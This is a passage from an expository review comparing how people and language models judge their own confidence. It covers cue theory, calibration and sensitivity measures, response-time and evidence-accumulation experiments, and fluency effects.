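# How people and language models judge their own confidence: response time, fluency, consistency and other cues

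## What a confidence judgment is and what counts as a cue

A confidence judgment is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. Psychologists study these judgments as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People now get much of their advice from language models, and Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that users need some way to tell which answers to rely on. Computer scientists have therefore taken up the subject too.

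Suppose we ask a person and a language model, "What is the capital of Australia?" The person thinks for a few seconds, answers "Canberra" and, when asked how sure they are, says 80%. We ask the model for its best guess and a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that guess is to be right, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) did with five open models. It writes "Canberra" and then "0.95". Neither can look up the answer. The person may be going by how quickly the name came to mind, how tempting Sydney seemed as an answer, or a half-remembered geography lesson. It is less obvious what the model's 0.95 depends on.

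A cue is any signal from which a judge could infer confidence. Some cues are also available to onlookers. For example, Steyvers and Peters mention that people use a person's response time when deciding how much confidence to place in them.

### Direct access or inference

An older view holds that people read the strength of a memory directly. Koriat (1994), in *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, describes how this view explains the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows a word one cannot currently recall. People would first establish that the word is in memory, and only then try to retrieve it. Koriat (2012) finds the same assumption behind theories of other judgments. In these theories, students predicting which items they will remember report the strength of the memories they have just formed, and people stating confidence in an answer report the strength of the memory that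 produced it. On this view, the accuracy of confidence needs no separate explanation, because a strong memory produces both a right answer and a feeling of certainty.

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, proposed instead that people infer the state of their memory from cues, mostly by rules of thumb that they apply without noticing. Koriat sorted the cues into three classes:

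- Intrinsic cues are properties of the material. The pair "cow–milk" looks easier to learn than "citizen–fox".
- Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how often or how long a student saw an item, and what the student did with it, such as forming a mental image.
- Mnemonic cues come from the person's own mental processing, such as how familiar an item seems or how easily it comes to mind.

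Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can affect a judgment by two routes. A student may believe that repetition helps and raise a prediction for that reason. Repetition may also make the item easier to process, and the student may then base the prediction on that ease without thinking about repetition. An experimenter who sees only that repetition raised the prediction cannot tell the two routes apart.

The framework began with predictions of future recall, but it also covers confidence in an answer already given. Koriat and Adiv (2015), in *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, distinguish judgments based on information from judgments based on experience. For example, someone's confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital is based on information if they remember that parliament sits there, and on experience if the name just came to mind quickly. Most researchers in the field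 now favor the view that confidence involves some form of inference, though Koriat and Adiv leave open whether inference is needed for a question like "What is your name?"

Koriat's first experiment shows why the direct-access view lost support. Thirty-two undergraduates studied 50 Hebrew word pairs for five seconds each. After each pair, they estimated, from 0% to 100%, their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first. They were tested after studying the whole list. Half of them then studied the same list again and took a second test. The extra round raised their recall by 30 percentage points but their predictions by only 16. Across all participants, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and predictions were 35 points higher. If recall and predictions both depended on the strength of the same memory trace, anything that strengthened the trace should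 have raised them about equally. The students instead gave too little weight to repetition and, if anything, slightly too much to difficulty.

Krasnoff and Souza (2024), in *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later*, think that researchers dropped the idea of direct access too early. Students usually make these predictions seconds after seeing an item, while it is still in working memory, the small store of information that a person can use immediately. They could be judging the strength of that short-lived memory quite accurately, and making wrong predictions only because its strength is a poor guide to what they will remember later. Krasnoff and Souza had 30 students study 200 colored objects in sequences of two or four. Longer sequences worsened the students' immediate memory for the colors but did not affect their performance on the final test. The students still predicted better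 long-term memory for objects from the shorter sequences. Three further experiments, one of them with word pairs, gave the same pattern.

This fits a direct reading of working memory, but it does not rule out inference, since the students could see how long each sequence was and may have believed that short ones are easier. Krasnoff and Souza say the study does not address whether the cue account is adequate. Even if people do read the strength of working memory directly, they are still using it to predict performance on a later test, and it could mislead them like any other cue. Koriat's general point therefore still holds that the accuracy of these judgments is "not guaranteed" and depends on how well the signals people use predict the outcome.

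### Cue validity and cue use

Cue validity is how well a cue predicts whether an answer is right, and cue use is how much a judge's confidence depends on the cue. The distinction goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people make judgments from imperfect indicators. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the model to nurses. One set of correlations links each piece of clinical information to the patient's actual condition, and another links the same information to the nurse's judgment. A nurse can rely heavily on an indicator that has little to do with the patient's condition, or overlook one that is closely related to it.

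The same happens when people judge themselves. Concrete words are easier to remember than abstract ones and people expect this, so *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* lists concreteness among the cues that make predictions of recall more accurate. People also predict better memory for words in large type, but type size often makes no difference to recall. Ackerman (2023), in *Bird's-Eye View of Cue Integration*, describes a worse case, in which people read explanations of solutions with or without uninformative illustrations. With the illustrations, people thought they had understood better, but their actual success was lower. People can also neglect a factor that does matter. Ackerman (2019), in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, reports that people solved more problems in a multiple-choice format than when they had to type an answer, but their confidence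 did not reflect the difference.

A cue's validity is fairly easy to measure, because a researcher only needs to know the cue's value for each answer and whether that answer was right. Its use is harder to measure, and the evidence for use comes in three grades.

Correlation is the weakest evidence that people use a cue. Across many kinds of task, people are less confident in answers that took them longer. They may be using response time as a cue, but hard questions take longer and also lower confidence in other ways, for instance by bringing several competing answers to mind, so the correlation would appear even if people ignored time.

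A researcher can do better by checking whether the cue still predicts confidence after controlling for difficulty or for other cues. Ackerman and Hagar Zalmanov did this in 2012 with word puzzles by analyzing right and wrong answers separately. Within each group, slower answers still came with lower confidence, although time could no longer predict correctness. Ackerman's 2023 method does this with separate regressions that predict success and confidence from the same set of cues. A cue with a different weight in the two predictions indicates a bias. These analyses can only control for what the researcher has measured, so two right answers can still differ in how hard they were to reach.

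The best evidence comes from changing the cue alone. Ackerman's example is a 2010 experiment by Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber. They showed people a problem, then a proposed solution after either a short delay or one 50 to 300 milliseconds longer. People accepted solutions more often when they appeared sooner, whether the solutions were correct or incorrect. Difficulty cannot explain this result, since the problems and solutions were the same in both conditions. Ackerman ranks plain association as the weakest evidence and manipulation with identical items as the strongest. The 2019 review also treats the analysis of right and wrong answers as nearly equivalent to a manipulation, which seems to overrate it.

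### How to get a confidence score from a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. There are three main ways to get a confidence score from a model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods by these three ways: ten use token probabilities, 13 use the consistency of repeated answers, and four use the model's statements about itself.

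With token probabilities, the researcher measures how probable the model's answer was. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of a single letter. For a longer answer, the researcher has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. If "Canberra" consisted of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole word would be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which here is √0.36 = 0.6, so that an answer does not score low merely because it is long. In another variant, which Steyvers and Peters credit to Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, the researcher asks the model in a second query whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the score.

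A token probability is the probability of some text given the text before it. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and varied only what preceded it. The answers' average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. An answer such as "Canberra" therefore has no single token probability, and any probability reported for it has to be accompanied by the prompt.

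Repeated sampling measures confidence without access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the same question several times, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If eight out of ten runs give "Canberra", the score is 0.8. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, call this self-consistency. With few runs the score is coarse; with two, it can only be 0.5 or 1.

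Verbal confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, like the 0.95 in the opening example. It tends to cluster at a few numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that the five most common values made up 92% of the confidences Qwen3-32B stated. The digits of a stated confidence are tokens, so the model also assigns probabilities to digits it did not write. When a score took these alternatives into account, the five most common values made up only 1% of the scores.

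Steyvers and Peters call verbal confidence explicit and the other two kinds implicit, because an outside observer works out the score for those two. Token probability and agreement between runs may both predict whether "Canberra" is right, but that does not show that either affected the stated 0.95. That number might come from the same signal that produced the answer (a first-order account) or from a separate evaluation of the answer (a second-order account). Agreement would be hard to use as a cue, because a model that answers once has no record of what it would have written on nine other runs.

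Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Del and colleagues let their models write up to 60,000 tokens per attempt. Repeated sampling therefore takes a lot of compute, because every extra answer requires another full trace. The trace also provides possible cues that a model answering immediately does not have, such as the trace's length and any doubts expressed in it.

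### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence judgments can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Sensitivity, which many psychologists call resolution, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Computer scientists usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives the common version, which sorts answers into ten equal bands of confidence and finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

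Take a judge who answers ten questions. Of five answers given at 90% confidence, three are right, and of five given at 60%, two are right. The share of right answers is 0.60 in the upper band and 0.40 in the lower one, so

ECE = (5/10) × |0.60 − 0.90| + (5/10) × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

The judge is off by 25 percentage points on average. Both errors are overconfidence, but ECE uses only the size of each error, so an underconfident judge could get the same score.

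For sensitivity, a common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The judge in the example has five right and five wrong answers, which makes 25 pairs:

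- In 9 pairs the right answer has 90% and the wrong one 60% (3 × 3).
- In 4 pairs it is the other way round (2 × 2).
- In the other 12 both have the same confidence (3 × 2 at 90%, and 2 × 3 at 60%).

AUROC = (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 15/25 = 0.60.

This judge's confidence carries only a little information about which answers are right. Suppose the judge had said 60% instead of 90%, and 40% instead of 60%. Each number would equal the share of right answers, so the ECE would fall to zero. The AUROC would still be 0.60, because the order of the answers would be the same.

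A judge can be well calibrated and have no sensitivity. A judge who says 70% every time, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero. But the AUROC is only 0.5, because right and wrong answers all get the same confidence. Someone with time to check three answers out of ten couldn't use these ratings to choose which three.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real data. In Koriat's word-pair experiment, the students who studied the same list twice underestimated their recall by about 5 percentage points in the first round and about 18 in the second. Yet they got better at predicting which words they would remember, as the rank correlation between their predictions and their recall rose from 0.58 to 0.67.

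AUROC is often the fairer measure for comparing cues because it does not require scores to be on a probability scale, which is why Del and colleagues chose it. But it tends to vary with how good the judge is at the task. Steyvers and Peters raise this problem about a comparison by Trent Cash and colleagues, who found people and language models about equally sensitive but did not control for differences in accuracy.

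The choice of protocol can matter as much as the choice of measure. Steyvers and Peters write that studies have consistently found token probabilities to track accuracy better than verbal confidence does. In the Qwen3-32B tests, verbal confidence did better, by about four points of AUROC. Kim and Kang's results suggest one way such disagreements can arise. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, verbal confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. On the same answers, token probability scored lower (0.568) when they read it after the bare question and higher (0.757) when they read it after the original prompt.

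## Response time as a cue to one's own confidence

People rarely know in advance how hard a question will be for them, but the time they take to answer it is a clue. Suppose a student answers 1,000 problems, half easy and half hard. The student gets 95% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones right, and is slow on 20% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones. Suppose also that, within each half, slow answers are right as often as fast ones.

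| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | 100 (95 right) | 350 (210 right) | 305 of 450, or 68% |
| Fast answers | 400 (380 right) | 150 (90 right) | 470 of 550, or 85% |

In this example, response time helps a student judge their confidence only if they can't tell easy problems from hard ones. Such a student should be about 85% sure of a fast answer and 68% sure of a slow one. If they could tell the difficulty, they should ignore response time and be 95% sure of every easy answer and 60% sure of every hard one. The same arithmetic applies to any signal that tends to increase with difficulty, such as the length of a reasoning model's trace.

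Response time is often a valid cue in practice. In *Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times*, Weidemann and Kahana (2016) analyzed data from 171 young adults who studied lists of words and then judged whether each word on a test was old or new. Correct "old" answers took 773 milliseconds on average and incorrect ones took 943, while correct "new" answers took 967 and incorrect ones took 1,065. Weidemann and Kahana then ranked the answers by speed, treating faster answers as more confident. Using this ranking with the answers distinguished old words from new ones considerably better than using the answers alone, though somewhat less well than using the participants' own confidence ratings.

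Slow answers also come with lower confidence in everyday tasks. In *How Sure is the Driver?* (2024), people deciding whether to turn left through a gap in traffic were less confident when they took longer, with a correlation of −0.27. This correlation does not show that they based their confidence on how long they took.

### How evidence and time combine

One family of models explains why hard decisions take longer: people accumulate evidence until they have enough of it. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, applied such a model to a task in which people judge whether a cloud of dots is moving up or down. Most of the dots jump about at random. The share that move together, called the motion strength, sets the difficulty. The model has four steps:

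1. Each moment of viewing supplies a little noisy evidence about the direction. Stronger motion makes this evidence more reliable.
2. Two running totals, one for "up" and one for "down", add up the evidence as it arrives.
3. The first total to reach a fixed bound ends the decision and determines the choice. The response time is the time this takes, plus a delay for seeing the dots and making the response.
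4. Confidence is the probability that the choice is right, given the state of the totals and the time elapsed. People can learn this relationship from experience.

The losing total can distinguish a sure decision from an unsure one, because the choice is more likely to be right when that total is far behind the winning one. The winning total is always at the bound when the decision ends, so it is the same in both cases.

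A simpler version with a single total shows why time matters. Let x be the total evidence for the chosen direction and t the viewing time in seconds. The evidence arrives at an average rate of m per second, with random noise of variance 1 per second. If the person knows the size of m but not the direction, the odds that the choice is right are e^(2mx), which do not depend on t. With m = 1 and x = 1.5, the odds are about 20 to 1, a 95% chance of being right, whether the total took one second or four to accumulate.

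Now suppose the person does not know how strong the motion is and regards all rates as equally likely beforehand. Then

P(right) = Φ(x / √t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. With x = 1.5, the probability is 93% after one second but only 77% after four. The longer a given total took to build up, the more easily noise alone could have produced it. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, credit this dependence on evidence divided by the square root of time to Moreno-Bote. As in the example of the student, time matters because the difficulty is unknown.

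People might not use time as an ideal judge would. In most earlier accumulation models, confidence depended on the evidence alone, and its correlation with time was a by-product of difficulty. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (2024) considers another possibility, that the bound changes during the decision. If people settle for less evidence the longer they wait, their confidence would fall with time even if it depended only on the evidence.

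### Lengthening a decision without changing its accuracy

Kiani and colleagues first looked at how response time and confidence vary together. Six young adults each completed between 1,400 and 3,000 trials of the dot task. When ready, they looked at a bar above the dots to answer "up" or a bar below the dots to answer "down". Looking at the left end of the bar meant a guess, and looking at the right end meant certainty. Because a single eye movement gave the choice, the response time and the confidence, they had no time to reconsider before rating.

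All six observers were more confident when the motion was stronger, and at any given strength they were less confident in slower answers. The link between speed and confidence held even when the observers repeatedly saw the same sequence of dots, so chance differences between displays cannot explain it. But moment-to-moment changes in the observers might, such as a lapse of attention that makes an answer both slower and less certain.

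Five of the six observers were also more confident in their errors when the motion was strong than when it was weak. Signal detection theory, a standard account, holds that confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the dividing line between the two answers. It predicts low confidence in errors on strong motion, because noise has to overcome a strong signal to produce them and usually does so only narrowly. Kiani and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to time, since strong motion made even wrong answers fast.

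This pattern alone cannot show that people use time to judge their confidence. Hellmann and colleagues point out that in many other tasks, confidence in errors falls as the stimulus gets stronger, as signal detection theory predicts. They also have a model that produces the rise without using time, by assuming that people separately notice how clearly they can see the stimulus. They then added time to the model by dividing the evidence by t^λ, where λ = 0 means that time makes no difference and λ = ½ gives the square root in the formula above. In two experiments, one with briefly shown gratings and one with moving dots, the version with time came much closer to people's actual confidence in their errors, so time does help to explain the pattern.

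A better test has to change how long a decision takes without changing its accuracy. Comparing two tasks with equal accuracy is not enough, because the tasks may differ in other ways that affect confidence. In *Confidence guides priority between forthcoming tasks* (2021), 29 people performed equally well in two conditions, but in one they answered faster (0.65 seconds against 0.85) and were more confident (average ratings of 89 against 86). The stimuli in the faster condition also varied less, which could have raised confidence by itself.

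In a second experiment, with five observers, Kiani and colleagues instead altered the dots partway through a decision. On half of the trials with no overall motion or very weak motion (3.2% of the dots moving together), they replayed the last few frames in reverse order for 160 milliseconds, so an upward drift became a downward one. If the observers were adding up evidence, the reversed frames should have roughly canceled the frames before them. The decision would then return to an earlier state, but more time would have passed.

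The reversed frames lengthened response times by 223 milliseconds on average. Observers were right on 74% to 81% of the weak-motion trials, and the reversal had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The pooled data covered 1,395 trials, enough to detect a change of about 4.5 percentage points. Confidence still fell, significantly in four of the five observers. The drop was about as large as expected from the extra time, given how each observer's confidence normally varied with response time. No observer reported noticing anything unusual about the display.

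Unlike a correlation, this result rules out difficulty as the explanation, because the trials with and without the reversal had the same motion strength and observers did about equally well on both. Their confidence still fell with the reversal, so it must have depended on something that the reversal changed but that predicted whether they were right only weakly or not at all, which is cue use without cue validity in the terms used earlier.

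It is less clear what that something was. Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that reversed frames cannot cancel the random activity in the observer's own brain, which keeps adding noise to the totals. The reversal also showed the observers some motion in the opposite direction, and conflicting evidence might lower confidence however long the decision takes. A bound that drops over time could also contribute, because a longer decision would end with less evidence, but then accuracy should have dropped too. Accuracy did fall slightly, though not significantly, and in four of the five observers confidence fell by more than that change would predict. Most likely, people judge their confidence partly from elapsed time or something closely tied to it, such as how fast the evidence is building up.

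### Confidence after the choice

People can also become more or less sure after answering. van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, studied this with a similar dot task. Participants moved a handle to one of four targets, each representing a direction (left or right) and a confidence level (high or low). The dots disappeared as soon as the hand began to move. Six people took part, and the analysis covers the four who performed the task well enough.

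Signals take time to travel from the eye to the hand, so roughly the last 400 milliseconds of motion came too late to affect the initial choice but could still affect what happened next. On 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, depending on the participant, participants started moving their hand toward one target and then swerved to another. All four changed their confidence more often than their choice of direction. The late motion tended to support their choice when they went from low to high confidence, and the other direction when they went from high to low. These changes earned participants between 0.72 and 1.12 extra points each on average.

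van den Berg and colleagues explained the changes by letting the accumulation continue for a short, fixed period after the choice. They also compared their model of the initial decisions with two reduced versions, using log likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data. Leaving time out of the confidence calculation lowered the log likelihood by between 63 and 1,180, depending on the participant. Leaving out the balance of evidence lowered it by between 2,301 and 3,749. Both mattered, but confidence depended much more on the evidence than on the time.

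These results make it harder to choose between first-order and second-order accounts. Most experimenters ask for confidence after the answer, when the participant may have processed evidence that the answer did not take into account. Confidence will then match accuracy somewhat less closely, and a researcher could take this difference as a sign that a separate process evaluates the answer. In this task, a single process that ran a little longer was enough to explain the difference. The same may not be true when people search their memories or reason through a problem, because a second look could involve quite different thoughts.

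If people gather more evidence before rating their confidence in an answer, the time they take to give the rating might indicate how sure they are. Several models predict that people give high ratings faster than low ones, and earlier studies had found this. Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, suspected a simpler cause, that people are quickest to press the key they press most often. They reanalyzed three datasets, with 201, 443 and 75 participants, who made simple visual judgments and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They grouped the participants in each dataset by the rating they used most.

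In all 12 groups, the most common rating was also the fastest, so people who mostly answered 1 gave their 1s faster than their 4s. The earlier studies probably found a link between speed and high confidence because most of their participants favored high ratings. Chen and Rahnev do not dispute that late evidence can change confidence. Their results are also consistent with the swerving hand movements, since van den Berg and colleagues did not infer confidence from the speed of a rating.

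The researchers suspect that frequently used keys speed up the choices too. If so, part of any response time is unrelated to how hard the question was. Some people are also slower than others. Across participants, average choice time and average rating time correlated at between 0.41 and 0.69. A slow answer is therefore more informative when compared with the same person's other answers.

### Time the problem takes and time people choose to spend

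A student might spend five minutes on an exam question because it is hard, or because it carries a lot of marks. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, argue that these have opposite effects on confidence. People should be less sure of an answer when they needed the extra time, since that is a sign of difficulty, and more sure when they chose to spend it, since they expect the effort to help.

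In one experiment on confidence, 46 students solved two kinds of visual puzzle, choosing from four answers for each puzzle. Half of the puzzles were worth one point and half were worth five. The students spent longer on the five-point puzzles (38.7 seconds against 34.8) and were more confident in their answers to them (69.9% against 67.0%). Among puzzles with the same value, however, slower answers came with lower confidence. Confidence fell from 73% for the faster half of answers to 61% for the slower half on one-point puzzles, and from 77% to 63% on five-point puzzles.

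One kind of puzzle, in which the students had to continue a series of symbols, was too hard. They got 24.5% right, about what they would have got by guessing, and response time could not predict which answers were right. The students were still less confident in their slower answers (a rank correlation of −0.22), and their average confidence was 68%. On the other puzzles, where they had to fill the gap in a grid of symbols, they got 59% right. Slower answers there were less likely to be right, with a correlation of −0.31 between time and accuracy, and the correlation between time and confidence was −0.38. The students therefore used response time as a cue in both tasks, but more strongly in the one where it predicted accuracy. Even in that task they also used other information, since controlling for time only reduced the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy from 0.44 to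 0.35.

The extra time spent on the five-point puzzles did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 43.1%, against 40.7% on the one-point puzzles. Koriat and colleagues found the same with word pairs. Students studied the more valuable pairs for 4.2 seconds instead of 3.5 and expected to remember more of them (66.9% against 63.0%), but their recall was nearly the same for both (68.7% and 68.8%).

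The extra time may not be what made people more confident. Koriat and colleagues changed the stakes, and the time changed as a result. They also presented the five-point puzzles as "gift items" that the student was lucky to get, which could have made students more hopeful however long they took. Independent evidence suggests that stakes can affect confidence other than through response time. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* (2020) reports six experiments in which people were less confident when trying to avoid losses than when trying to win. They usually responded more slowly too, but their confidence was still lower in the experiments where this slowing was much smaller or absent.

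Time pressure can reverse the usual pattern, so that people are more confident about the items they studied longer. In another of Koriat and colleagues' experiments, 48 students studied sets of six words so that they could later supply a missing word from each set. They believed that they had 15 minutes for 40 sets and were unlikely to finish. They spent more time on the easy sets than on the hard ones, and a short study time often meant that the student had given up. Among students for whom every set had the same value, the average prediction of success was 50% for the sets they studied longer and 27% for the rest. They were right to expect a difference, since they later recalled 31% and 14%, respectively.

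So slowness does not always make people less confident. Similarly, Hellmann and colleagues note that people instructed to answer quickly in visual tasks are less confident. Koriat and colleagues propose that people first attribute the time they spent either to the problem or to their own decision to try harder, and only then judge how sure they are. Their experiments do not show how people make this attribution, but people can report the two kinds of effort separately. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* (2023) describes a study with six listening tasks, in which people's ratings of how much effort a task demanded varied from task to task, while their ratings of how much effort they had chosen to put in stayed about the same.

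### Which part of the delay counts

Response time includes the time needed to find an answer and to deliver it. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) lengthened only the delivery time. Students judged whether the conclusions of short logical arguments followed from the premises. They gave a quick first answer with the mouse, rated how likely it was to be right on a seven-point scale, and then had unlimited time to reconsider. On half of the trials, the mouse pointer moved so slowly that the first answer took about three seconds longer.

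Slowing the mouse did not significantly change confidence in either of two experiments with 40 students each. The average confidence rating was 5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow mouse in the first experiment, and 4.57 and 4.48 in the second. But students were less confident when they took longer to start moving the mouse, with an average correlation of −0.17 in both experiments. This suggests that confidence depends on how long it takes to reach an answer rather than how long it takes to deliver it.

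Stewart and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. The students knew that the mouse would sometimes be slow and could hardly miss it when it was, so they may have discounted the delay as irrelevant. The reversed dots in Kiani and colleagues' experiment lengthened the decision itself rather than the delivery of the answer, and nobody noticed them. Either difference could explain why the reversed dots lowered confidence and the slow mouse did not. Testing an unnoticed delay in delivering the answer would help to show which difference matters.

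*Does decision confidence reflect effort?* (2023) more directly challenges the idea that faster answers feel surer. When participants had to use more physical force to respond, they answered faster, but their accuracy and confidence didn't change. Their confidence should have risen if the idea were right. The paper contrasts this with Kiani and colleagues' result. In that study, the reversed frames appeared while observers were still watching and deciding, though the paper gives a delay between seeing the dots and choosing as an example of the method. The two results are compatible if the force requirement only made people move faster. But the paper takes the faster answers to mean that participants had gathered less evidence, which would mean they decided sooner without feeling any surer.

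People may also judge their confidence by effort, using time as a rough indicator of it. Stewart and colleagues mention earlier memory experiments in which people expected to remember words less well after writing them with their nondominant hand, although their recall was no worse. Writing this way is difficult as well as slow, whereas a slow mouse only adds time. Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, assumes that people base predictions about their learning on the effort they feel and not on study time itself. Effort and time are difficult to separate in a hard decision, because a person who takes longer has usually also worked harder and may have had more conflicting thoughts. Giving people false feedback about their speed could separate the two, since it would change how long they think they took but not how hard they worked.

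## Fluency and familiarity: how easily an answer comes to mind

Fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, recalls or produces something. Response time measures it only roughly, because someone may think of an answer at once and still spend several seconds checking it. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, count both the speed and the likelihood of retrieval as signs of fluent retrieval. In a language model, the token probability of an answer is a rough counterpart to fluency.

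Fluency is easy to confuse with familiarity and accessibility. For the question "What was Buffalo Bill's last name?", fluency is how easily an answer such as "Cody" comes to mind. Familiarity is how well someone recognizes the question itself, perhaps from films about Buffalo Bill, and it can be high even if they have no answer. Accessibility is how much the question brings to mind, right or wrong. That might include a Wild West show, a name beginning with C, or the surname of another frontiersman, Wild Bill Hickok.

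### Making an answer come more easily

In 1993 Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay changed how easily answers came to mind to test whether people use fluency as a cue. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes their experiments. People first read a list of words and then answered general knowledge questions. When the list included the right answer to a question, such as "Cody", people gave that answer faster and more often, and were more confident in it. When the list included a related wrong answer, such as "Hickok", they were more likely to give that answer, and to give it confidently.

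Reading "Hickok" on a list is no evidence that it was Buffalo Bill's name, so the extra confidence in wrong answers shows that people relied on a cue that was not valid in this setting. Ease may not have been the only cue, since some people may have remembered seeing "Hickok" on the list and taken that as a hint. Kelley and Lindsay argued, however, that the effect could occur without any conscious memory of the list.

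In an experiment that Benjamin and colleagues cite, Lee, Narens and Nelson presented words too faintly or briefly for people to notice, so people could not have been following a hint. This raised people's predictions that they would remember the words but did not affect their recall. The experiment measured predictions about memory, not confidence in an answer.

Answering the same question several times also makes people more confident, but no more accurate. The answer comes faster each time, but they may also remember having given it before, which is a separate cue.

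People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, and researchers often attribute this to fluency. In *The Illusory Certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) analyzed how confident people were in such judgments across three experiments, with 247 participants and 29,490 judgments in total. In all three, ten minutes after the first exposure, people were more confident in their judgments of repeated statements, even when they had judged the statements to be false. Whether a statement was actually true made no difference to this effect.

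### Easy to recall now, harder to recall later

How easily an answer comes to mind can be a good guide to whether it is right but a poor guide to whether one will remember it later. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people expect easy retrieval to predict good later recall, using three tasks in which it does not.

In the first, 80 students answered 20 trivia questions, pressing a key as soon as each answer came to mind. They also estimated their chance of recalling each answer about 20 minutes later, on a blank sheet of paper and without seeing the question again. They then labeled maps of US states for ten minutes before taking the recall test. The fastest quarter of answers took 2.8 seconds on average and the slowest quarter took 10.0. Students expected to recall the fast answers better but actually recalled the slow ones better. Response time had a rank correlation of −0.35 with predicted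 recall and 0.13 with actual recall. Benjamin and colleagues explain that a longer search leaves a richer memory of the search, which helps when there is no question to prompt the answer.

This experiment measured how fast students answered but did not manipulate it, so students might have been judging by how well they knew each fact, which would also have made the answer faster. Benjamin and colleagues reply that better knowledge should then have improved recall too, and it did not. This rules out the possibility that students were accurately predicting their recall, but they could still have believed, wrongly for this test, that well-known facts are easier to remember.

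In the second task, 103 students saw six lists of 13 words. After each list, they wrote down the words they could remember, in any order, and predicted whether they would recall each one again at the end of the session. The table groups the words by how early the students wrote them down.

| Order of first recall | Predicted later recall | Actual later recall |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52% | 49% |
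| Second quarter | 53% | 62% |
| Third quarter | 51% | 62% |
| Last quarter | 42% | 60% |

The students were least optimistic about the words that had taken them longest to produce, although they later recalled these about as well as those in the middle. They did worst on the words they had written down first. Many of these came from the end of the list and were still in short-term memory, so they were easy to produce but not well learned. Retrieving them easily also gave the students little useful practice.

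The students had chosen the order of recall, so in the third task the experimenters decided what to test. Fifty-four students studied 50 short lists of five word pairs. After each list, they saw the first word of one pair, tried to recall the second, and predicted whether they could recall it again at the end. They recalled the fifth pair best immediately after the list and worst at the end, yet they predicted better final recall for it than for the three middle pairs.

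This is better evidence than the first two tasks provide, but the fifth pair differed from the others in more than ease. Students could tell that they had just seen it and may have believed that recent items are easier to remember. The result also fits Krasnoff and Souza's suggestion that people sense the strength of working memory directly. It still shows that many people predict how well they will remember something later from how well they remember it now. However, only students whose immediate recall was below the median raised their predictions for the fifth pair.

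### How much comes to mind, right or wrong

When no complete answer comes to mind, people can still have a feeling of knowing. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that they infer it from whatever the search for the answer has turned up:

1. The question starts a search of memory.
2. The search brings up fragments, such as letters, related names or facts about the topic. Some belong to the right answer and others do not.
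3. People cannot directly tell which fragments are right, so they judge by how many there are and how easily they come.
4. The feeling of knowing is accurate if most of the fragments are right.

Koriat tested this with 30 students and 40 meaningless four-letter strings, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second. After 18 seconds of naming colors, the students reported as many of its letters as they could, estimated their chance of picking the string out of eight options, and then tried to pick it out.

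| Letters reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of recognition | 18% | 21% | 40% | 64% | 88% |
| Actual recognition | 12% | 53% | 51% | 70% | 90% |

To separate the effects of right and wrong letters, Koriat compared trials with the same number of right letters. When students reported more wrong letters, their average estimate was higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, but their recognition was worse in 15 of 19. In two trials, students reported four wrong letters, which were the previous trial's string, and their estimates averaged 90%.

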